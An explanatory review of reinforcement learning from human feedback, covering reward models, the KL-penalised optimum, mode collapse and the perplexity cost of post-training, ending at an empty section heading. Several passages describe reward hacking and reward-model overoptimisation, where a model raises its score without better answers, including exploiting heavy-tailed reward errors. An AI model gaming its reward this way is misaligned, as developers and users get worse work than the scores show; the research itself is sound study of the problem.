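# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: does it improve a language model's reasoning or weaken its predictions?

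## Base models, reward models and the two claims in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and ask people which of several answers they prefer. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and the release of ChatGPT later that year made the method famous. RLHF is now one of several stages of post-training, which is all the training that follows the base model.

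Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning from human feedback does to a model besides making it easier to use. Some hold that training on rewards improves reasoning, especially when the reward depends on each step of a solution. Others hold that it makes the model's answers more pleasant to read but its predictions less accurate. Both camps have measurements, but they often use the same name for different quantities.

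### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To train a base model, developers run it over an enormous body of text and check, at each position, the probability it gave to the token that followed. The log loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text reads "She poured the tea into the cup" and the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 would give 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss.

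Perplexity is the exponential of that average, and a lower value means better prediction. For the single word "cup" it is e to the power 1.39, which is 4, so the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. For a longer passage, one averages the losses before taking the exponential, so three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 also give a perplexity of 4.

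Log loss is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If "cup" follows in 60 per cent of such sentences and "pot" in the other 40, a model that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.67 nats. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.98, because the extra loss on "pot" outweighs the small saving on "cup". So training pushes a base model towards the real frequencies of text, including those of clumsy, mistaken and irrelevant text.

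A base model's output can look odd to anyone who expects an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base. It named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a federal deadline on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model's rambling output is not obviously a worse prediction of what a web page might say next.

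### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

InstructGPT is still the textbook case of the pipeline. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in this order:

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, for a set of about 13,000 prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
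2. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, from 6 pairs for four answers to 36 for nine.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, and the gap between two answers' numbers stands for the log odds that a contractor would prefer the higher one. A gap of 1.1 means a 75 per cent chance.
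4. On 31,000 prompts without any human labels, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty, which is a charge for moving the model's probabilities away from those it had after SFT, kept the changes in check.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. However, the reward used to train InstructGPT was only a rough measure of human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training groups with 69.6 per cent accuracy. The contractors themselves agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. A high reward also does not guarantee that an answer is true. Lambert points out that the preferred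 answer in a pair is often incorrect, though better than the other.

Each of these steps moves training further from text prediction. SFT keeps the base model's log loss, but developers usually apply it only to the answers, so the model isn't trained further to predict what a user will write. Reinforcement learning drops the log loss and uses a score for the whole answer, with no "actual next token" to compare against. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning ability lost through training a model to behave as people want, and they reversed much of the decline by mixing ordinary next-token training back in.

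Few developers now follow the 2022 recipe unchanged. Many replace steps 3 and 4 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs and needs no separate reward model. Many also add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. The order of the stages also varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, with gains at each stage. The developers of Apertus 1.5 8B put reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a further alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). Some experimental models skip the imitation stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) includes six "RL-Zero" versions of Olmo 3, which the developers made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

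*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training pipeline from Amazon. It began with SFT on nine million examples, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction-following, then three stages of training in tool use, and finally RLHF. The team ordered the stages mainly by their risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better, and considered the learned preference score the most vulnerable. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on creative-writing prompts, as judged by another language model, from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed at 90.0.

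Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages. If the chatbot is better at mathematics or worse at predicting text, RLHF may have contributed little to the change. The term is also ambiguous. Some researchers use "RLHF" for DPO as well, and in Chang and colleagues' final stage the "human feedback" came entirely from an existing reward model, with no new human labels.

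### Three sources of reward

A reward can come from human preference, from a judgement of each step in a solution, or from a program that checks the answer. The choice matters because a wrong method can produce a right answer. If a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, a program that checks only the answer would reward the solution, while an accurate judgement of each step would mark the cancellation as an error.

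A program that compares the result with 1/4 gives full marks. Such programs take little compute, their verdicts are hard to dispute, and they need no learned reward model. In the reasoning stage of Chang and colleagues, 83.5 per cent of the prompts asked for a final answer in a marked box, and software compared that answer with a short reference answer. In the coding stage, a solution earned 1 if it passed all the selected tests and 0 otherwise. The method works only for tasks with a checkable result, and it does not assess how the model got there.

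Judging each step is meant to catch errors such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) argues for it on the grounds that language models do reach correct answers by incorrect reasoning, so a reward for the answer alone can reinforce bad steps. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step, typically from labels that mark it as correct, neutral or incorrect. These labels are expensive when people write them. A common substitute is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and record how often it gets the right answer. The paper notes that this estimates the chance of future success, not whether the step is valid. Crossing out the sixes would score highly because it leads to the right answer every time.

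Human preference is the loosest of the three and applies most widely. A person comparing two explanations of the fraction may notice the bad step, or may choose the friendlier, better organized explanation. Poems, apologies and travel advice have no answer key or agreed steps, so preference may be the only signal available for them.

Preference and step-by-step judgement both require a learned reward model, because no one can write down the rule or employ enough people to score every answer during training. A hybrid, the outcome reward model (ORM), learns from labelled solutions to predict whether a final answer is right. It is useful when the reference answer is unavailable, but training can proceed without it when a program can check the answer.

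### Choosing answers and changing the model

A reward model can be used in two ways. One is to sample several answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N sampling. As Lambert stresses, this does not modify the language model, so its weights and its perplexity on any text stay the same. The user gets a different mix of answers, including any that score well by exploiting a weakness in the reward model, but switching off the selection restores the original behaviour. The other use is to train the language model against the scores, as in step 4 above, which changes the weights for every later use. Rejection sampling also selects the highest-scoring answers, but it counts as training because the developer then fine-tunes the model on them.

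If a process reward model (PRM) picks correct solutions out of a hundred candidates more often than an outcome reward model (ORM) does, that shows it can recognise good work the language model could already produce, but not that training against it would make the model produce such work more often. Training is also a harder test of the reward model. Pan and colleagues explain that as the language model changes, its text moves further from the reward model's training data, so scores that were reliable on a fixed batch of solutions may become unreliable. Selection results can't support the claim that RLHF weakens prediction either, because selection doesn't change the language model's probabilities.

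### What each side claims

The case that RLHF improves reasoning is strongest when the reward depends on correctness rather than preference. Pan and colleagues call RLHF in its usual form "ill-suited for the rigorous demands of reasoning" and see more promise in rewards for correctness and sound steps. Lambert is more favourable to preference training, arguing that style is closely tied to information and that RLHF done well raises scores on popular tests. Lambert also argues that post-training is far from superficial, because reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. But much of that evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which doesn't use human preferences. Whether it counts in favour of "human feedback" depends on how broadly the term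 is defined, since people who mark the steps of a proof are giving feedback about validity rather than about what they like.

On the other side, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models trained with RLHF predict text worse than their base models. They call the ability to predict arbitrary documents "world modeling" and the ability to pursue goals in conversation "agent modeling", and they suspect a trade-off between the two. Their proposed explanation, which they don't claim to have proved, is that a model has to make its own text predictable to write a long and coherent answer, so it concentrates probability on a few continuations. To predict other people's documents, it has to spread probability as widely as those documents vary. They suggest that future systems might combine both kinds of model. They also grant that higher perplexity on ordinary web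 text is unsurprising, since the model was no longer being trained to predict it. The finding becomes a serious objection to RLHF if the damage extends to predictions that people want from a chatbot.

Whether RLHF weakens a model's predictions depends on what "prediction" means. It can mean predicting text, which perplexity measures. It can mean calibration, where about 80 per cent of the answers to which a model assigns 80 per cent probability are right. Or it can mean predicting people and events, such as how voters will respond to a survey question or whether a central bank will cut interest rates. A model can lose the first ability and keep the others. After post-training it may give a low probability to the next line of a rambling web page, because it has learned to answer briefly and stop, and still give sensible odds on an election when asked. Conversely, a base model with excellent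 perplexity may be of little use as a forecaster if users can't get it to answer questions directly.

"Reasoning" also has several meanings. Most test scores report first-attempt accuracy, the share of problems that a model gets right with a single answer. A stricter standard requires valid steps, so a right answer reached by faulty reasoning fails. A third sense is the range of problems a model can solve in several attempts, where one right answer is enough. In the coding stage of Chang and colleagues' experiment, training on program-checked rewards raised the model's first-attempt accuracy on a set of competitive-programming problems from 68.6 to 75.9 per cent. The share it solved within eight attempts rose less, from 85.1 to 87.4 per cent. Most of the first-attempt improvement therefore came from problems that the model could already solve within eight attempts.

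## How a reward changes a model's probabilities

For an idealised training run, we can calculate exactly how a reward changes the probability of each answer and how much log loss it adds. The calculation starts from InstructGPT's loss for training the reward model and its objective for training the language model against that reward model. All logarithms below are natural.

### The reward model's loss

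Suppose a contractor has ranked K answers to a prompt x. In each pair of answers, call the preferred one w and the other l. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model r to minimise

loss = − average of log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

The average runs over the K(K − 1)/2 pairs for each prompt, and then over prompts. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts the gap between two scores, which is in log odds, into a probability. If that probability is 0.75, the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.29 when the contractor preferred the higher-scoring answer and −log 0.25 = 1.39 when the contractor preferred the other one. The reward model is therefore also a predictor trained on log loss, but it predicts people's choices instead of the next token. Statisticians call this link between scores and choices the Bradley–Terry model.

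The reward model's training loss depends only on the differences between the rewards for different answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of those rewards leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

### The objective for the language model

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model's weights change to maximise

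objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( new(y | x) / SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log new(t) ]

E denotes an average. In the first average, x is a prompt and y is an answer written by the model in training. new(y | x) is the probability the model now gives that answer, and SFT(y | x) is the probability it gave after supervised fine-tuning. The log of their ratio, averaged over the new model's answers, is the KL divergence, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence. In the second average, t is a passage from the base model's training data. Since log new(t) is the negative of the passage's log loss, this pretraining term rises as the model gets better at ordinary text prediction, and γ is its weight.

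Ouyang and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to 0.02 and the pretraining coefficient γ to 27.8, and used eight times as many pretraining passages as training answers. The KL penalty keeps the model close to the SFT model, which already differs from the base model, and it applies only to answers to users' prompts. The pretraining term applies to documents and raises the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

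### The probabilities that maximise it

Leave out the pretraining term, take a single prompt, and write old(y) for the probabilities before reinforcement learning. What remains is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two parts fit under one logarithm:

objective = −β Σ new(y) log( new(y) / [ old(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The values in square brackets don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ old(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns them into a probability distribution, the target. The objective is then

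objective = β log Z − β KL(new, target)

The first term is a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the best the model can do is to equal the target:

new(y) = old(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this short proof in an appendix. If people prefer one answer to another by three to one, the reward gap is log 3, and training at β = 1 triples the relative odds of the preferred answer. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, training would multiply those odds by 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, though a real run may stop far short of that optimum.

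The formula also covers DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges it to express the reward through the two models' probabilities: r(y) = β log( new(y)/old(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, in which Z cancels because both answers in a pair share a prompt. DPO has no separate reward model, but it still affects the model's probabilities because it aims at the same kind of optimum.

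### The cost in log loss

Taking logarithms of the solution gives the new loss on any continuation:

−log new(y) = −log old(y) + log Z − r(y)/β

If the text to be predicted still follows the old distribution, averaging over it gives

added log loss = log Z − (expected reward under old)/β

This quantity is the KL divergence between the old and new distributions, with the average taken over the old one. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every continuation earns the same reward.

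Take a restaurant review that begins "The soup was", with three possible continuations and a reward that favours cheerfulness.

| Continuation | Reward | Old probability | New, β = 1 | New, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| fine | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| delicious | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Perplexity on old text | | 2.8 | 3.9 | 9.4 |

At β = 1, the three weights are 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 2.793, gives the new probabilities. The expected reward under the old distribution is 0.7, so the added loss is log 2.793 − 0.7 = 0.33 nats. The loss rises from 1.03 to 1.36 nats and the perplexity from 2.8 to 3.9. At β = 0.5, the added loss is 1.21 nats.

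The KL penalty doesn't measure this loss, because it averages over what the new model writes, whereas perplexity averages over the text to be predicted. Suppose two continuations each have a probability of 0.5 and training cuts one of them to 0.001. The KL divergence in the penalty is 0.69 nats, while the loss on text that follows the original probabilities rises by 2.76 nats. Cutting the continuation to one in a million leaves the divergence at 0.69 but raises the added loss to 6.2. A training log can therefore show a modest KL divergence even when the model has become very bad at predicting text it no longer writes.

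### When the loss is certain

The reward is certain to add loss only if the old model already matched the text to be predicted. Suppose instead that the old model's probabilities were too negative, and real reviews say "cold" 20 per cent of the time, "fine" 30 per cent and "delicious" 50 per cent. The same formula applies, but the expected reward is now taken over the real text, which makes it 1.3. At β = 1 the loss changes by 1.03 − 1.3 = −0.27 nats, and perplexity falls from 3.7 to 2.8, because the reward moves the model's probabilities closer to the real frequencies. At β = 0.5 it moves them too far, and perplexity ends slightly higher than it started.

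Developers can do this on purpose with a reward for accuracy. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the right answer to a sum, and a program gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. At β = 1, the probability rises to 0.54. The loss falls by 0.58 nats on an answer key, but rises by 0.12 nats on a web forum where only 30 per cent of posters get the sum right. Whether the model has become a better predictor therefore depends on whether it is supposed to predict the answer key or the forum. In principle, if the old model gave every real continuation some probability, setting r(y) to β log( real(y)/old(y) ) would correct any error by making the new distribution equal the real one. Nobody can calculate that reward without knowing the real frequencies, but rewards for honest confidence use a related idea.

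The derivation also applies only to the probabilities of answers to the training prompts. It doesn't determine how the model's predictions of other text, such as newspaper articles or forum threads, will change, and a model with unlimited capacity could leave them untouched. If those predictions get worse, it is because the same weights produce both kinds of text, so a change made for one also affects the other. The size of this effect has to be measured.

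### The reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The old model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the new model is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r) is that probability and Z is the chance that a random text from the old model is inoffensive, so the formula is Bayes' rule. The new model's probability for a text is then the old model's probability for it, given that the text is inoffensive.

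On this reading, the trained model still predicts, but only a selected part of the world's text, so its higher perplexity on the rest is unsurprising. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know how often something happens, such as how often diners complain.

The Bayesian account is also less convincing when β is small. A β of 0.02 amounts to counting the same piece of evidence fifty times, and a careful reasoner wouldn't do that with a single contractor's judgement. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian account but notes that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. It doesn't explain why reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in experiments at Anthropic,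 and it gives little guidance on choosing β.

They argue for the penalty because without it (β = 0), the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or shares it among texts that tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because giving any probability to a lower-scoring text reduces the expected reward.

### Collapse by design

A positive β rules out that extreme case. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the optimum keeps a non-zero probability on every output that the old model allowed, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They compare two answers, a and b, so that Z cancels:

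log( new(a)/new(b) ) = log( old(a)/old(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

If the old model found two correct proofs equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, the higher-reward proof becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as probable as the other. The lower-reward proof keeps a non-zero probability, but the new model will practically never produce it. If that proof appears in real text, the model's log loss on it is about 100 nats.

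When two answers get the same reward, the last term is zero and the odds between them don't change. This is usually the case for correct answers in RLVR, where a program gives each one a reward of 1. If the old model was a thousand times as likely to write one valid proof as another, the new model will be too, whatever the value of β. Training moves probability from wrong answers to right ones but keeps the proportions among the right ones the same.

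GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They asked it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1.0 for either number in the correct format. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. This collapse is greater than the formula predicts, since equal rewards should have preserved the original odds. This is probably because, with a small β, almost nothing pulls the model back when chance sampling tips it towards one number. The optimum therefore explains part of the collapse, and the training process appears to add more.

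Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty opposes but doesn't remove, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, focus on the direction of the KL divergence in RLVR. GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that direction is the main issue, because in their analysis reversing it still left rare correct answers improbable. Their fix raises the reward of good but improbable answers so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. With it, many runs of the integer task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. But a model that spreads its probability evenly over good answers will still mispredict text in which people use some of them far more than others.

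### Optimising the reward too far

So far this section has treated the reward as correct by definition. But a language model trained hard against a learned reward model will end up producing answers that the reward model scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

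The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and with a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the curves were

best-of-N: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between different methods.

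Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model keeps lengthening its answers even when that no longer improves them. Random error in the proxy would only slow the rise in the gold score, at least under the simple assumptions they analysed.

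The damage from over-optimisation is separate from the added log loss. In the soup example, any move towards the reward raises perplexity, even early on, when people would prefer the new answers. Over-optimisation starts later, when further moves towards the reward make the answers worse by people's actual preferences, which the reward was meant to measure.

The KL penalty did little to prevent overoptimisation. Raising β made training converge earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They ran most of their reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty, and the gold score still improved before it fell. This counts against Korbak and colleagues' stronger claim that RLHF succeeds because the model stays close to a target distribution, not because it maximises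 reward. But the training algorithm also limited the size of each update, which may have had some of the same effect as the penalty.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts instead of the gold score. The curve fitted well, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty can work if the reward model's errors are independent of true quality and very large errors are sufficiently rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are more common, a model can get an enormous average reward by occasionally producing an answer with a gigantic error. This barely increases the KL penalty, and the answers are no better than before.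 The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked safe in this respect. Using the best adversarial text they could find 1 per cent of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. But they doubt that the errors are independent of quality in practice.

The newest study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), examines how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Under that law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the ceiling by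 only about 40 per cent. The square-root form fitted the peak scores closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm reached 0.990, so the data for that model barely distinguish the two. Besides using best-of-N, they applied the formula new(y) = old(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z directly, by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers to each test prompt, and found the same pattern. They have not yet tested the law on human preferences or on a language model whose weights change in training.

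## Predicting text after RLHF

The formulas for an idealised training run give the log loss that a reward adds on the training prompts, but not how far the damage spreads to other text. Li and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this in 2024. They compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that developers had trained further on preferences: Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, both built on Llama 2, and an RLHF version of OLMo. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text:

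- Wikipedia, a general web crawl called C4, and scientific preprints
- BBC news stories and preprints that appeared after the models' development
- Humpback, a set of instructions with answers
- three sets of conversations with assistants: OASST1 and Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" collections

The RLHF models did worse than their base models throughout, including on the conversations. Li and colleagues found the chat results the most informative because these models learned to produce chats. But training on a reward raises a model's log loss on any text that follows its earlier probabilities, chat or not. Conversations also include users' messages, which developers usually leave out of the training loss.

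RLHF made Llama 2 models worse at ranking the possible next words, so their higher perplexity does not come only from exaggerated differences between the words' probabilities. Li and colleagues tested the ranking on LAMBADA, a set of stories in which the model has to guess the last word, and counted the wrong guesses that each model ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion one. Exact matches fell from 68.4 to 56.7 per cent in the small model but only from 67.6 to 66.5 per cent in the large one, so in the large model RLHF mostly disturbed the order of the alternatives to its best guess.

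They then fine-tuned the base and RLHF models on each collection, and the RLHF models still did worse. Li and colleagues conclude only that the lost ability is not trivial to recover. The RLHF models started out worse, so they may have needed more training. In *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat for an unrelated purpose, to stop the order of the options from affecting its answers. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell from 17.0 to between 15.4 and 15.9, which closed roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the gap with the base model.

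Later studies found the same kind of gap. *BehaviorBox* (2025) found that perplexity was higher after RLHF on text from Dolma, an open collection that includes web pages, academic papers, books and code. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports perplexities for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) measured how well models compress text. Compression depends directly on log loss, so the paper's scores for Seed-OSS-36B can be converted to the perplexities below.

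| Model | Text | Base | Post-trained | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia | 12.7 | 17.0 | 0.30 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Mixed | 6.1 | 9.2 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Wikipedia | 18.1 | 50.1 | 1.02 |

The models differ in size, vocabulary and training, so the table doesn't show that the problem is growing. But Yuan and colleagues compared several model families before and after post-training and found larger losses in the latest ones.

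### Acting and predicting

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to what a model needs to write a long answer. When the RLHF models continued their own text, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base models gave it well below 0.7 on average, both on their own text and on human writing. The RLHF models narrowed their predictions this sharply only on their own text. On human writing, they gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did.

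The researchers also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that base and RLHF answers contained about the same share of distinct short phrases, but the RLHF answers still shared far more long passages. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60 per cent of the RLHF answers, and about a quarter shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. When asked how Python differs from JavaScript, an RLHF model repeated the same long phrases in the same order across its answers and varied the wording in between. Li and colleagues call these phrases "anchor spans" and think they work as an outline.

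An outline helps because small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of sending an answer off course, only 5 per cent of 300-token answers stay on course. At 0.1 per cent, 74 per cent do. Li and colleagues generalise this with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the highest achievable sum of immediate reward and discounted expected future value. If the next situation is random whatever the agent does, planning is useless. An agent that can choose its next situation does at least as well as one with the same options and less control. So a model writing its own text gains by making its future text predictable, but a model predicting other people's documents gains nothing from this. Li and colleagues conclude that a model of fixed capacity must lose some ability at one task to improve at the other.

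The argument shows that writing and predicting require different probabilities, but it doesn't rule out one model providing both, because a language model's probabilities depend on the preceding text. A model could favor a few continuations at the start of an assistant's answer and spread its probability over many in the middle of a novel.

Some evidence suggests that base models already work this way. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the "branching factor", the effective number of next tokens a model chooses among as it writes. Post-training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A base model's branching factor also dropped quickly when it was given a short opening in the style of a chatbot, such as "Sure". The opening didn't change the model's weights, so the model could still predict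 other documents as well as before. This weakens the claim that the trade-off is fundamental, though training a model to narrow its choices by default may still make its predictions worse in practice.

### Which stage does the damage

Li and colleagues' RLHF models had also been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so their results can't be attributed to preference training alone. The comparisons in the table have the same problem.

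Seed-OSS has two base models, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without. By Yuan and colleagues' measure, the two differ by only about 0.002 bits per token, while the post-trained version is 0.59 bits worse. This suggests that instruction examples do almost no harm to prediction when they are mixed into a large body of ordinary text. Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger loss to advanced reinforcement learning, but with their data they can't separate its effect from that of any earlier fine-tuning.

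Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can change a model less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor* (2025), researchers trained models on new tasks and measured how much of their earlier ability they kept. On science questions, reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy as SFT with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model. Smaller divergence went with less forgetting. The important difference was whether the model learned from its own answers. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, moved the model much further from the base model, as SFT did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting, but the correlation between forgetting and KL divergence was only 0.52. Both studies measured scores on other tasks, not perplexity, so they are only indirect evidence about text prediction.

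Reinforcement learning raises perplexity on text close to its training prompts. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sampled solutions to mathematics problems from a base model and tracked their perplexity during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model being trained assigned lower probability to these solutions, whether they were right or wrong. In the idealised optimum, every correct solution would have become more probable, so training had concentrated on a few of them. The trained model's own solutions also became easier for the base model to predict. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that a base model's internal activations predicted an RLHF model's future tokens better than the RLHF model's activations predicted the base model's. This fits the idea that training selects a narrow part of what the base model could already write.

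The best stage-by-stage figures measure variety instead of perplexity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* covers 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
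|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

SFT did the most damage in both of the full pipelines, and reinforcement learning did little. The reinforcement learning used checkable rewards, so DPO is the only preference stage in the table. DPO's effect depended on how much variety SFT had left. The Think model had learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so DPO had little variety left to remove. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT stage and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. This restored some of the lost variety, and DPO then removed much of it.

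Even the SFT figure may partly reflect reinforcement learning, since the Olmo model learned to copy answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which were both trained with it. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but was much less reliable. Its versions solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

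Researchers still disagree about how SFT affects the variety of a model's answers. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made answers less varied than SFT did. Liu's more recent comparison, summarised in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), also attributes the loss of variety to the preference stage, since SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), SFT left some models too narrow and others too varied, depending on the model and the data. These results are compatible if the effect of SFT depends on how varied its examples are. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that in Tülu 3, the probabilities for an answer's first token became more concentrated at every stage, from SFT through DPO to RLVR.

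### Sameness across models

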